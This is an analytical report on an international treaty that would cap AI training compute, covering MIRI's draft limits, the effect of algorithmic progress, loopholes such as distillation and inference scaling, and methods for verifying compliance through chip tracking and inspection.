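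If the second version is right, a treaty that limits the largest runs to 10^24 FLOP without limiting total compute would ease the shortage that might otherwise slow research, at least for methods that work at the permitted size. Each near-frontier experiment would need less compute, so a data centre that could have done one run of 10^26 FLOP could do a hundred of 10^24.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson calls the shortage of compute one of the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI algorithms faster and faster without additional hardware. But the ceiling in the example with σ = 0.5 depends on the starting point. A critic of how Davidson and others use the formula imagined a world with today's chips and a single slow researcher called Bob. By the same reasoning, billions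 of superintelligent researchers could hardly work faster than Bob, which is absurd. So if people are now scarcer than chips, the ceiling could be far above present research effort even with σ below 1.

Davidson evidently doesn't think the objection is fatal. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, he and Houlden give such an explosion about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. Both figures are judgements that assume AI has already taken over AI research.

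### What freezing experiment compute might do

Modellers at the AI Futures Project have estimated how much a freeze on compute growth would slow AI progress. In their model, with Daniel Kokotajlo's preferred parameters, AI takes over the coding in AI research in 2030, and superintelligence follows 1.33 years later. If compute for experiments and training stops growing at the start of 2027, AI takes over the coding in 2039 instead, and superintelligence comes well over five years after that. A freeze at the start of 2029 delays the coding takeover by only about a year, because developers keep the chips they already have.

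The estimate is based on interviews and surveys, which suggest that ten times as much experiment compute raises research effort by a factor of about 2.5. The modellers assume that a hundredfold increase in coding labour raises it by a factor of two or three. Given how fast each input is growing, they attribute about 70% of the growth in research effort to experiment compute. If experiment compute stopped growing, algorithmic progress would gradually slow towards 30% of the speed it would otherwise have had, averaging about half that speed over the first twelve years. The rest of the delay comes from the lack of growth in training runs.

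The table applies these speeds to the earlier example of a limit at 10^24 FLOP and a danger level of 10^27. At half speed, what used to be one year of progress takes two, so a threefold yearly reduction becomes about 1.7-fold.

| Speed of algorithmic progress | Lifetime if the yearly reduction was 3 | Lifetime if it was 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 6.3 years | 3.0 years |
| Half | 12.6 years | 6.0 years |
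| 30% | 21.0 years | 10.0 years |

The lifetimes in the lower rows are probably too long, because progress slows only gradually. They also depend on states freezing the compute for experiments, which a limit on single training runs doesn't do. The modellers used an unreleased version of their model, and its most important number comes from asking people.

A freeze on compute would do little to prevent a discovery in year two that improved algorithms tenfold, because researchers would have missed only a year or two of compute growth. Cutting existing compute would work faster. Removing 90% of the chips used for experiments would immediately slow progress by a factor of 2.5, by the modellers' figures.

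### When AI systems do the research

Automation would increase research labour without hiring anyone. In the model of Whitfill and Wu, once an AI system can replace a human researcher, labour becomes

L = H + (A × K_inf) / c

where H is human labour, K_inf the compute for running AI systems, and c the compute that one AI researcher needs. Better algorithms (a higher A) let the same chips run more AI researchers, who then improve the algorithms further. If labour can easily replace experiments (σ above 1), progress accelerates without new chips as long as φ + λ is above 1. If σ is below 1, the shortage of experiments eventually stops the acceleration unless φ alone is above 1, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. A treaty that limits only training leaves K_inf free to grow.

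AI systems already do much of the work at the big AI companies. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude, Anthropic's model, writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before its coding tool came out in early 2025. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Its researchers estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, made them about four times as productive. At OpenAI, the median researcher's spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August, according to a company chart that Willison (2026) describes.

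Lines of code and money spent don't measure discoveries, however, and Anthropic found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. People may overestimate how much the tools help them. Faster coding also doesn't help much when researchers are waiting for chips.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* asks when the feedback would be strong enough for progress to accelerate with human labour and compute held constant, which makes it directly relevant to a pause. Progress accelerates if

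r × e × s > 1

The first factor, r, is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so r is about 1. The last factor, s, is the gain in capability from better algorithms, about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for every 2.7-fold increase in efficiency. The middle factor, e, is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the index. Progress therefore accelerates if each point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

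To estimate the actual value, the economists compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scored 16 points lower. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, as Anthropic's researchers believe, each point added about 9%. The economists think fourfold is very likely too high. A doubling, the top of the range in a survey of technical workers by the research organisation METR, would give only about 4%. On these numbers, the feedback is not yet self-sustaining, though it seems to be getting stronger.

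The threshold is as uncertain as the measurement. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, Ho's best guess, and the other inputs stay the same, r rises to about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%. The fourfold figure would then be enough. In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* doesn't help here because its model of automated research deliberately leaves out compute bottlenecks.

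AI systems might also speed up some parts of research and then stall. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks only the low-hanging apples. METR looked for this pattern in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a recent record. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, AI agents have so far made only small contributions. People in the contest have still made training much faster using small experiments, although some of their improvements may not work in large runs.

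## Designing a training compute limit that can be adjusted

Algorithms would probably keep improving under a compute limit, though more slowly, so the limit has to come down over time. A treaty needs a reliable way to count compute, a cautious initial limit and a procedure for lowering it. The draft by Scher and colleagues includes all three.

### Why drafters count FLOP

MIRI would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but developers only find out what a model can do after training it, when it may be too late to contain. Training compute is a substitute with four claimed advantages: developers know it before training starts, outsiders can check it, it reflects cost, and it roughly reflects capability.

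The first claim holds up well for pre-training, because the rule C ≈ 6 × N × D needs only the number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D), and the developer chooses both in advance. The total is harder to predict in reinforcement learning, because the model's attempts can get longer as training goes on. The total also depends on what counts as an operation. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports a measured factor of about 8.3 instead of 6 for its own pre-training runs, mainly because the chips repeated some calculations to save memory. At that factor, a run of 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP by the formula would take about 1.04 × 10^24 on the chips, just over MIRI's limit. The draft counts the operations "done", so it presumably includes the repeats, but a treaty should state this explicitly.

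Outsiders can check total training compute only as well as they can monitor the chips. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues) points out that cloud companies already bill customers by the chip-hour. Those chip-hours can be converted into FLOP. A developer with its own data centre is harder to check. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of a developer that claims to spend 80% of its compute on inference while using the whole site for one large training run.

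The cost of training is a good argument for a compute limit near the frontier, but a weaker one for a low limit. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4 cost much more than $100 million to develop, and researchers estimate that Google's Gemini Ultra cost $70 million to $290 million. Few organisations can spend that much, so inspectors would have few to watch. But a run of 10^24 FLOP costs only about a million dollars, and the price is falling.

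The link between training compute and capability is the least reliable. Algorithmic progress weakens it over time, and some specialised models may be dangerous at a small size. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but set the threshold at 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. MIRI replies that compute tracks capability better when a treaty also restricts research on algorithms, so the case for measuring FLOP depends partly on those restrictions.

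Pistillo and colleagues conclude that a compute threshold should serve only as a filter that triggers further scrutiny. They are writing about domestic regulation, where a developer whose harmless model crosses the threshold has to do some extra reporting and testing. Under a pause, the same developer could not build the model at all. Errors from relying on a FLOP count therefore do more harm in a treaty, but MIRI accepts them because testing finished models would come too late.

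### The numbers in MIRI's draft

Scher and colleagues propose four limits:

- No one may train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Developers must declare training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance, and inspectors must approve and may monitor them.
- No one may use more than 10^23 FLOP to post-train a model that existed before the agreement.
- No one may keep a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites.

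The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, even above 10^24 FLOP.

The ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, deliberately below the compute used to train good existing models. DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about four times as much. Scher and colleagues don't expect models trained with 10^24 FLOP and 2025 algorithms to be dangerous, and they want a buffer for progress made before the treaty takes effect. MIRI hopes that unacceptable capabilities are well beyond those of today's best models, but nobody knows how far, so it would keep new models behind the current frontier. Arms control treaties have set limits below what states already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

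The threshold of 10^22 FLOP is meant to avoid restricting hobbyists. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach it, assuming 8-bit calculations at half the rated speed, so nobody would cross it by accident. Models trained with that much compute have also appeared harmless so far.

The post-training limit deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP each and had published the weights of many of them. States cannot recall published weights, but they can stop people from modifying them heavily.

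The cluster limit of 16 H100s follows from the other numbers, because a cluster that size would need two years to reach the banned amount of training compute. Very few individuals own that many chips. A lower limit would be safer but harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find sites with 100,000 chips and could probably find those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect anything below 100 to be quite difficult. MIRI admits that even a limit of 16 probably can't be monitored reliably, yet Scher and colleagues say it might have to fall to eight.

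### How the approved-method list works

Before a monitored run starts, the developer must provide the training code, access to the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site check that the code uses only methods on the approved-method list, and the run can start only if both sides agree in writing. During training, the technical body can ask for copies of the model and order a halt if the model's capabilities look worrying.

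MIRI expects the list to contain methods that existed before the agreement. A newer algorithm in the code would be evidence that somebody had done prohibited research. The list covers network designs, training procedures and ways of selecting or generating data, but not techniques that leave the model's parameters unchanged, such as better prompts.

If the list works, the limit lasts longer. Methods from before the agreement don't improve, so their danger level stays the same. New methods can be used only below 10^22 FLOP, where nobody inspects the code, so their margin is measured from the danger level down to 10^22 rather than 10^24. With a danger level of 10^27 FLOP, that margin is a factor of 100,000 instead of 1,000. The limit would last 10.5 years instead of 6.3 if the compute needed fell threefold each year, and five years instead of three if it fell tenfold.

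In the tenfold case, a developer could not legally use the new method in a monitored run. Someone could still use it in a run just under 10^22 FLOP and get results that would previously have taken 10^23. The list therefore protects much more than the ban alone, as long as developers comply. MIRI acknowledges the remaining risk that an illegal discovery could make 10^22 FLOP enough for superintelligence.

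Inspectors would have to recognise a new method in code that its developer may have disguised. This would be particularly hard with data, because an approved way of filtering text can give much better results when applied with more skill, and it is hard to say when that becomes a new method. The technical body can also add methods to the list, and developers would have good commercial reasons to ask it to. A covert project would ignore the list.

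### What a FLOP count misses

**Further training of existing models.** A compute count that restarts with each training run leaves out the training a model has already had. Pistillo and colleagues cite a review that found post-training improvements that raised capabilities as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 30 would. Improvements of that size would make a model trained with 10^25 FLOP as capable as one trained with 5 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

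The usual remedy is to count training compute cumulatively. The European Union's AI Act counts pre-training, fine-tuning and other work to improve a model before release. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, also adds later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original total. A treaty with a single cumulative total would forbid any further training of models already above 10^24 FLOP, so Scher and colleagues give these models a separate allowance of 10^23 FLOP. But their draft treaty applies that allowance to a post-training run and has no explicit rule that successive runs on the same model add up. Without such a rule, a developer could do ten runs of just under 10^23 FLOP each and use nearly 10^24 FLOP in total.

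A developer can also build a new model from an old one. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes model expansion, in which a small trained model supplies some of the parameters of a larger one. The larger model then learns faster than it would from scratch. Cumulative counting can cover this too, if the old model's compute total is added to the new model's.

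Distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a large one, can require very little training compute for the small model. According to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026), DeepSeek used about 800,000 samples to pass on R1's abilities. Assuming 5,000 tokens per sample, training a 70-billion-parameter model on them once would take about 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP, which is far below the post-training limit and below even the monitoring threshold.

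*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes fixing this with secure processors that attach a "receipt" to each result, recording how much computation went into it. Model outputs and weights would both carry receipts, so part of a teacher model's total would count toward the total of a student model trained on its outputs. For data from outside the system, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes storing a digital fingerprint so that auditors can later check where the data came from.

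Receipts would not exist for text that models generated before the agreement or on ordinary chips. A treaty would also have to decide how much of the teacher model's training compute to count toward the student's total. If it counted all of that compute, nobody could distil any model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. If it counted only the compute used to generate the text, the loophole would hardly shrink.

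**Synthetic data.** Developers also generate text for training new models without trying to copy a particular teacher model. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and training on it takes 6. If a developer generates ten answers for every one it keeps, and the generating model is the same size as the one being trained, generation takes 20 FLOP per parameter for each token kept. The total is then 26, more than four times the figure for training alone. The EU includes the computation used to generate synthetic data in its cumulative count. Inspectors could apply the same rule in monitored data centres, though not to data that a developer buys elsewhere.

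A finished model can do better at inference if it reasons for longer, or if it produces many answers and a program picks the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU's threshold, Biden's former executive order and Britain's code of practice don't count this computation. It suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in one that can use more compute at inference. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but if they were right, a model at MIRI's limit could match one trained with a hundred times as much compute.

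Adding inference to the training total doesn't solve this, because developers can't know in advance how much computation users will spend on each problem. Pistillo and colleagues discuss a safety buffer, which means setting the threshold low enough to allow for later improvements. To allow for improvements equivalent to a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to between 2 × 10^23 and about 3 × 10^22.

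The alternative is to control how people use models. Ansari lists twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference, and finds that commercial providers already have the basic technology for fifteen. None of the twenty is adequate against a capable state that runs the models itself, which is the opponent a treaty has to guard against. Checking individual requests also raises more privacy problems than checking training runs.

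Scher and colleagues put fewer controls on inference because, as of August 2025, existing models didn't obviously seem capable enough for running them to advance the creation of superintelligence. That judgement may already be out of date, since Anthropic's model now writes most of the company's code. Scher and colleagues also warn that once simply running a model can do serious harm, a treaty has to control both training and inference.

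### Ways to lower the limit

**A fixed schedule** would write future reductions into the treaty, so that the limit falls without further negotiation. If it falls by a factor of s each year while algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of g, its lifetime becomes

T = ln(D/C) / ln(g/s)

where D is the danger level and C the limit at the start. If s is at least as large as g, the margin never shrinks. If the treaty assumes threefold progress and the true rate is tenfold, a limit that starts with a thousandfold margin lasts 5.7 years, compared with three years without a schedule. A tenfold discovery would reduce the 5.7 years to 3.8.

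The drawback is that negotiators have to guess the rate in advance, and credible estimates run from about 2 to 50. If they choose ten and the true rate is three, the limit falls to 10^21 FLOP after three years. Sixteen H100s can reach that in less than a day, so the treaty would ban a lot of harmless work.

**A technical body with delegated power** can adjust the limit in response to events. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body can change the FLOP thresholds immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change expires after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The Council initially consists of the United States and China, and each has a veto.

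Scher and colleagues point out that requiring consensus protects the treaty from pressure to relax it. The same rule also makes the treaty hard to tighten. In the tenfold case, the technical body could cut the limit from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP on the day of publication, but if either power objected, the old limit would return a month later. It would be safer to keep an emergency cut in force until both powers agree to lift it.

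Requiring advance approval makes the deadlock less serious. Inspectors from both countries must approve every run above 10^22 FLOP, so either country can block a run without changing the official limit. This matters because, at MIRI's assumed speed, ten thousand H100s would finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours, and lowering the limit afterward would not undo it.

Domestic laws use weaker or slower versions of delegation. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", which gives its developer extra duties. Article 51(3) requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, and lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons. An amendment takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, objects within three months, a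 period that either can extend. The default therefore favours change, unlike in MIRI's draft.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 training operations. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to this definition every year, starting by January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have let a government agency change the thresholds, but the governor vetoed it. President Biden's executive order on AI gave the Secretary of Commerce a similar power, which ended when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A treaty body would need a firmer legal basis than an executive order.

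The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a better precedent because it binds states. It sets a schedule of cuts and a procedure for changing them. Expert panels assess the evidence at least every four years. The parties can then adjust the cuts for chemicals that the treaty already covers, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and developed countries. An adjustment binds every party without national ratification. The treaty originally required countries only to halve their production and use of the main CFCs. An adjustment in 1990 required developed countries to phase them out fully by 2000, and another in 1992 moved the deadline to 1996.

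For AI, the most useful part of this procedure is that no single country has a veto, though the United States and China might not accept that. The procedure is slow. A proposal has to circulate for six months before the meeting, and an adjustment normally takes effect six months after the parties receive formal notice of it. It would therefore take at least a year to adjust the limit after a tenfold discovery, and ordinary progress during that time could cut the margin by a further factor of three or more.

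**A trigger tied to measured progress** would lower the limit automatically when tests showed that less compute was enough for a given capability. For example, if a model trained with 10^23 FLOP matched earlier models trained with 10^24, the limit would fall tenfold. Pistillo and colleagues discuss a related idea, a limit in "effective compute", which works like adjusting prices for inflation. A treaty might set the limit at 10^24 FLOP as of 2025 and use a formula to convert this into a lower figure each year.

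The formula would be hard to settle because nobody has agreed on how to calculate effective compute, and the result depends on which performance test the treaty uses. Published estimates of algorithmic progress differ so much that the parties could argue for years over whether the trigger had been reached. States that wanted a higher limit would also have a reason to understate how well new methods work.

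Under MIRI's draft, the technical body tests models from monitored runs and uses the results when it revises the thresholds. But if the approved-method list keeps every monitored run on old methods, the tests will show little progress even while people are discovering better methods elsewhere. To measure the tenfold discovery, the technical body would have to try the new method in its own secure experiments, and small experiments might not show how much compute it saves in a large run.

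The methods work best together. A schedule can handle steady progress. The technical body can use test results to correct the schedule, and it can make emergency cuts to the limit after a discovery. An automatic trigger seems too easy to dispute to be the main mechanism.

### The detectability floor

However the parties adjust the limit, they can only usefully lower it as far as inspectors can detect violations. Call the smallest detectable run M. Lowering the limit from C to M adds

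ln(C/M) / ln(g)

years to its lifetime. The danger level drops out of this formula, so the parties can calculate how much time they would gain without knowing it.

Suppose M is 10^23 FLOP. Lowering MIRI's limit from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP adds 2.1 years if algorithms cut the compute needed threefold each year, and one year if they cut it tenfold. The table shows the result for an illustrative danger level of 10^27 FLOP. It leaves out the approved-method list, so it applies to a limit on its own or to a treaty whose list has failed.

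| Yearly reduction (g) | Limit stays at 10^24 | Limit falls to 10^23 | Limit falls to 10^23, with a tenfold discovery in year two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.3 years | 8.4 years | 6.3 years |
| 6 | 3.9 years | 5.1 years | 3.9 years |
| 10 | 3.0 years | 4.0 years | 3.0 years |
| 16 | 2.5 years | 3.3 years | 2.5 years |

A single discovery that cuts the compute needed to reach a given capability tenfold cancels the whole gain from lowering the limit to its floor. The parties then cannot lower the limit further when the next discovery comes. A schedule that divided the limit by three each year would reach the floor in 2.1 years.

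Lower limits also restrict a larger amount of ordinary work. Pistillo and colleagues counted over 200 models above 10^23 FLOP, while Scher and colleagues counted 50 to 100 above 10^24 FLOP.

Even 10^23 FLOP is an optimistic value for M. A legal, unmonitored cluster of sixteen H100s would reach it in 73 days, so inspectors would have to notice misuse of a cluster that its owner is allowed to keep. Halving the permitted size to eight chips would only double the time to 146 days. If somebody hid a hundred H100s, a number that Scher and colleagues think could be hard to find, they could do about 3 × 10^24 FLOP of training in a year, which is three times the present limit and thirty times the lowered one. With the tenfold discovery, those chips could match a run that previously took 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

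## Verifying a training compute limit

A compute limit is only as effective as inspectors' ability to detect violations. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the inspectors' job into two parts. Inspectors must check that a state's declared uses of AI chips are what it claims and follow the rules, and that it has no large undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres.

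A state that wants to cheat will pick the route where it is least likely to be caught. If inspectors would catch 95% of violations in declared data centres but only 30% in hidden ones, the state will hide its data centre and face a 30% chance of detection. Using several detection methods on the same route does improve the odds of catching a violation. Three independent methods that each catch half of all violations would together catch 87.5%.

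Baker and colleagues think states could eventually have six largely independent methods of verifying compliance: security features in the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The last three are available now, although nobody knows how well they would work. The first three still need a lot of development, and until they are ready a determined state could probably get around them.

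### Tracking new chips

New chips are the easiest to track because so few factories make them. Scher and colleagues estimate that TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and think that only two or three plants can run the process used for most AI chips. Two or three companies dominate the high-bandwidth memory these chips need. Under the draft agreement, monitors would follow each chip from fabrication through packaging, testing and assembly to installation at a declared site. Any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Monitors would have more places to watch as China's chip industry grows.

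This monitoring is only a proposal. The existing measures are national export controls and manufacturers' sales records. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a global chip register, a record of each chip's successive owners, and identity checks on buyers. Factory monitoring has a precedent in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which allowed American and Soviet inspectors to monitor the gates of former missile plants, where they could weigh vehicles and x-ray some of them. But chips are much smaller than missiles, and it is harder to tell from the outside what they can do.

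Once the chips are in use, inspectors have to check that they are still where the register says. One estimate had Nvidia shipping 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024, so Baker and colleagues suggest checking random samples. If a fraction f of the registered chips is missing, a sample of n chips includes at least one missing chip with probability

1 − (1 − f)^n

Suppose the register lists 2 million chips. If 32,000 are missing, enough for a run of 10^27 FLOP in a year, a random sample of about 190 has a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. If algorithmic progress means that a covert project needs only 1,200 chips, the sample has to grow to about 5,000, and for 120 chips, to about 50,000. The calculation assumes that nobody can pass off a fake chip as a registered one, so each chip would need an identifier that is hard to copy.

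*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how chips could, in principle, report their location by answering messages from servers around the world. Signals take time to travel, so a fast reply shows that the chip is near the server. But the chip signs its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracts the key can fake the location. Scher and Thiergart think chips probably need better protection against tampering before this would work. Inspectors, by contrast, could start visiting data centres and counting chips immediately.

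### Finding and gathering existing chips

Chips already sold are harder to track. Scher and colleagues would start with the largest clusters, because they are the easiest to find and could train a forbidden model fastest. In their timetable, authorities register every cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The smallest covered clusters, down to 16 H100-equivalents, take until the second year. But their draft treaty gives states only 120 days to find and consolidate all covered clusters, so states that kept to the timetable would break the treaty.

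Satellites can find the largest sites from their buildings, electrical substations and waste heat. An H100 uses 700 watts, about as much as an average American home, so a cluster of 10,000 uses as much electricity as a town, but a cluster of 100 is easy to miss. To find clusters that small, the authorities would need sales records, interviews with technicians, informers and police work. These methods already exist, but foreign inspectors would depend on the host country to use them honestly.

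Smuggled chips are a particular problem because they may not appear in anyone's records. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. Even the lower number is three times what a one-year run of 10^27 FLOP would take. Barnett points out that tracking most of the world's chips doesn't help much if the remainder is enough for a dangerous run. States that expect a pause might also secretly stockpile chips beforehand.

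Under the draft agreement, large data centres would be monitored where they are. Owners of clusters below about 1,000 chips would have to move them to a monitored site but could still use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. They would need approval to move the chips again, and a broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals in use around the world. The same equipment could be used to guard AI chips, but there is no agreement to use it for that.

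Scher and colleagues would prefer to monitor chips remotely and leave them where they are. They expect the security features this requires to take another two to five years to develop, and one or two more years to add to existing chips.

### Telling training from inference

A declared data centre could keep running existing models, so inspectors would have to check that it wasn't also training new ones. One difference between training and running a model is the amount of data that passes between chips. During training, the chips constantly exchange corrections to the model's parameters. For a model with 70 billion parameters, one full set of corrections in 16-bit format is 140 gigabytes, while a thousand-word answer to a user is a few kilobytes.

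Scher and Thiergart would use this difference to make large training runs impractical. In their example, chips are in groups of 128, with fast connections inside each group and only slow connections to the outside. The slow connections are enough for text but not for the corrections. Inspectors would need to examine the cables and network equipment but wouldn't have to see any code. Scher and Thiergart think this would take only minor changes to existing technology.

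This method would not be enough for a limit as low as 10^24 FLOP, though. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, a single group of 128 H100s with no outside connection would reach that limit in about 91 days. It would pass 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins, in less than a day. The method looks much better for a limit of 10^26 FLOP, which one group would take about 25 years to reach. To enforce the 10^24 limit, the groups would have to be much smaller, or inspectors would need to know what the chips were computing.

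Power use gives some indication of what the chips are doing, but Baker and colleagues consider it too coarse to verify detailed rules. Scher and Thiergart also doubt it would work against a state trying to disguise its training. Reinforcement learning would probably be especially hard to recognise, because the model generates so much text during training.

A more thorough method is compute accounting. The operator declares every job and makes the code, data and intermediate versions of the model available for checking. Inspectors rerun randomly chosen pieces of the work to see whether they get the same results. They use a trusted cluster, a small set of computers that both sides help to guard, so that they can't take the operator's secrets. They then add up the computation in the declared jobs and compare it with how much the chips could have done, which they estimate from power use. If the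 two figures nearly match, the chips had too little capacity left for a secret training run.

The lower the limit, the less computing inspectors can leave unaccounted for. At the same assumed speed, a data centre with 100,000 H100s can do about 3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. If inspectors can't account for 1% of that, the operator could have used 3 × 10^25 FLOP for a secret run, about thirty times the draft agreement's limit of 10^24 FLOP. To rule out a secret run at the limit, they would have to account for all but about 0.03% of the data centre's computing. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for activities that use thousands of chips for several months, but 2,000 H100s would do about 10^25 FLOP in two months, ten times the limit. They also warn that measurements from outside the chip have significant margins of error.

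The table compares the main methods.

| Method | What inspectors see | Readiness, according to the 2024 and 2025 studies |
|---|---|---|
| Switching chips off | Whether the chips have power | Available |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Cables and network equipment | Needs minor changes to existing technology |
| Sensors for power and temperature | Physical readings, but no code | Nobody has a complete way to turn the readings into a reliable FLOP count |
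| Rerunning declared work | Code, data and versions of the model, inside a trusted cluster | Researchers have proposed tests, but states would have to build the clusters |
| Network taps | A sample of the data passing between chips | Full coverage would require redesigned hardware |
| Records signed by the chip | Which code and data produced a result | Limited versions exist, but are probably hackable |

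Records signed by the chip would give inspectors the clearest view. This approach could rely on Confidential Computing, a security feature that lets two parties run an agreed program on secret data without showing each other the data. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted it with Anthropic and OpenMined. But in 2024 Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of this and related technology. If the security features in existing AI chips could not be fixed, states might have to replace the chips. Baker and colleagues calculate that 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

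A secure processor beside each chip might avoid this expense. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

To begin sooner, the parties would need permanent on-site inspectors and would have to switch off any chips the inspectors couldn't check properly, as the draft agreement requires. Switching chips off is easy to verify, but it would stop people from using existing AI models on them.

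### Searching for undeclared sites

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than relying on finding secret data centres, because a state could build one underground, under water or inside what looks like another kind of facility. Inspectors would still have to search, because some chips will have escaped tracking. Scher and colleagues suggest checking places that use unusual amounts of electricity, such as aluminium smelters, in case somebody has converted one into a data centre.

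People may be a better source of evidence than satellites. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, Meta's on Llama 3 lists 529, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254, and these lists probably leave out many of the people who built and maintained the data centres. Any of these people might report a violation. The draft agreement would protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them and their families asylum. Regular private meetings between staff and inspectors would make it harder for a government to silence whistleblowers.

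A small, carefully chosen team would be harder to expose, particularly in a country that watches its scientists closely. A secret project will also need fewer people as AI systems take over more of the engineering. Baker and colleagues expect that some people would still have to run the organisation and maintain the data centre, but that leaves far fewer potential informants than a company has today.

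The draft agreement allows a challenge inspection when there is credible evidence of a secret site. The host country must grant access within 24 hours, and until then officials from another party can search vehicles leaving the site. But the Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The accused country must also approve the members of the inspection team. It would be safer to let an inspection go ahead unless the United States and China both objected, and to choose inspectors from a list agreed in advance.

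### Access to military sites

Military data centres are the most obvious place to hide a forbidden project, and states may refuse to let foreign inspectors into them. Barnett notes that a refusal is a problem even when the state is keeping to the agreement, because its rivals cannot know that it is. An uninspected military site with 1,000 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about twelve days at the speed Scher and colleagues assume.

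The best reply is that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of their nuclear forces. Under START I, the arms reduction treaty they signed in 1991, inspectors made hundreds of on-site visits in the first few years. The two sides also exchanged the coordinates and site diagrams of their strategic weapons, and nearly all the data their missiles transmitted during test flights. Baker and colleagues add that in nuclear arms control, representatives of the inspected country accompany inspectors at all times, which limits what the inspectors can learn.

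START shows that rivals will open very sensitive sites to inspectors when they want an agreement badly enough. But inspectors can count missiles without learning war plans, while checking what a military computer is running may reveal information its owner wants to protect. START is therefore a better precedent for counting AI chips at military sites than for checking what those chips are running.

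Scher and colleagues would allow lighter verification at sensitive sites, with more automated checks and less physical access. That might make the agreement easier to sign, but a government would then know where to put a secret project. A safer compromise would be to let escorted inspectors count the AI chips at military sites, and to require states to switch off or remove any beyond a small permitted number. Each country's armed forces may not accept having fewer AI chips.

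### How the cluster to be found shrinks

The number of chips that inspectors have to find depends on how much computation a violation takes. If 1,000 H100s run at 40% of their rated speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second, they reach 10^24 FLOP in

10^24 / (1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds

or about 29 days. Sixteen H100s at the same rate would take about five years. Scher and colleagues arrive at two years because their 8-bit assumption gives each chip about 10^15 FLOP per second.

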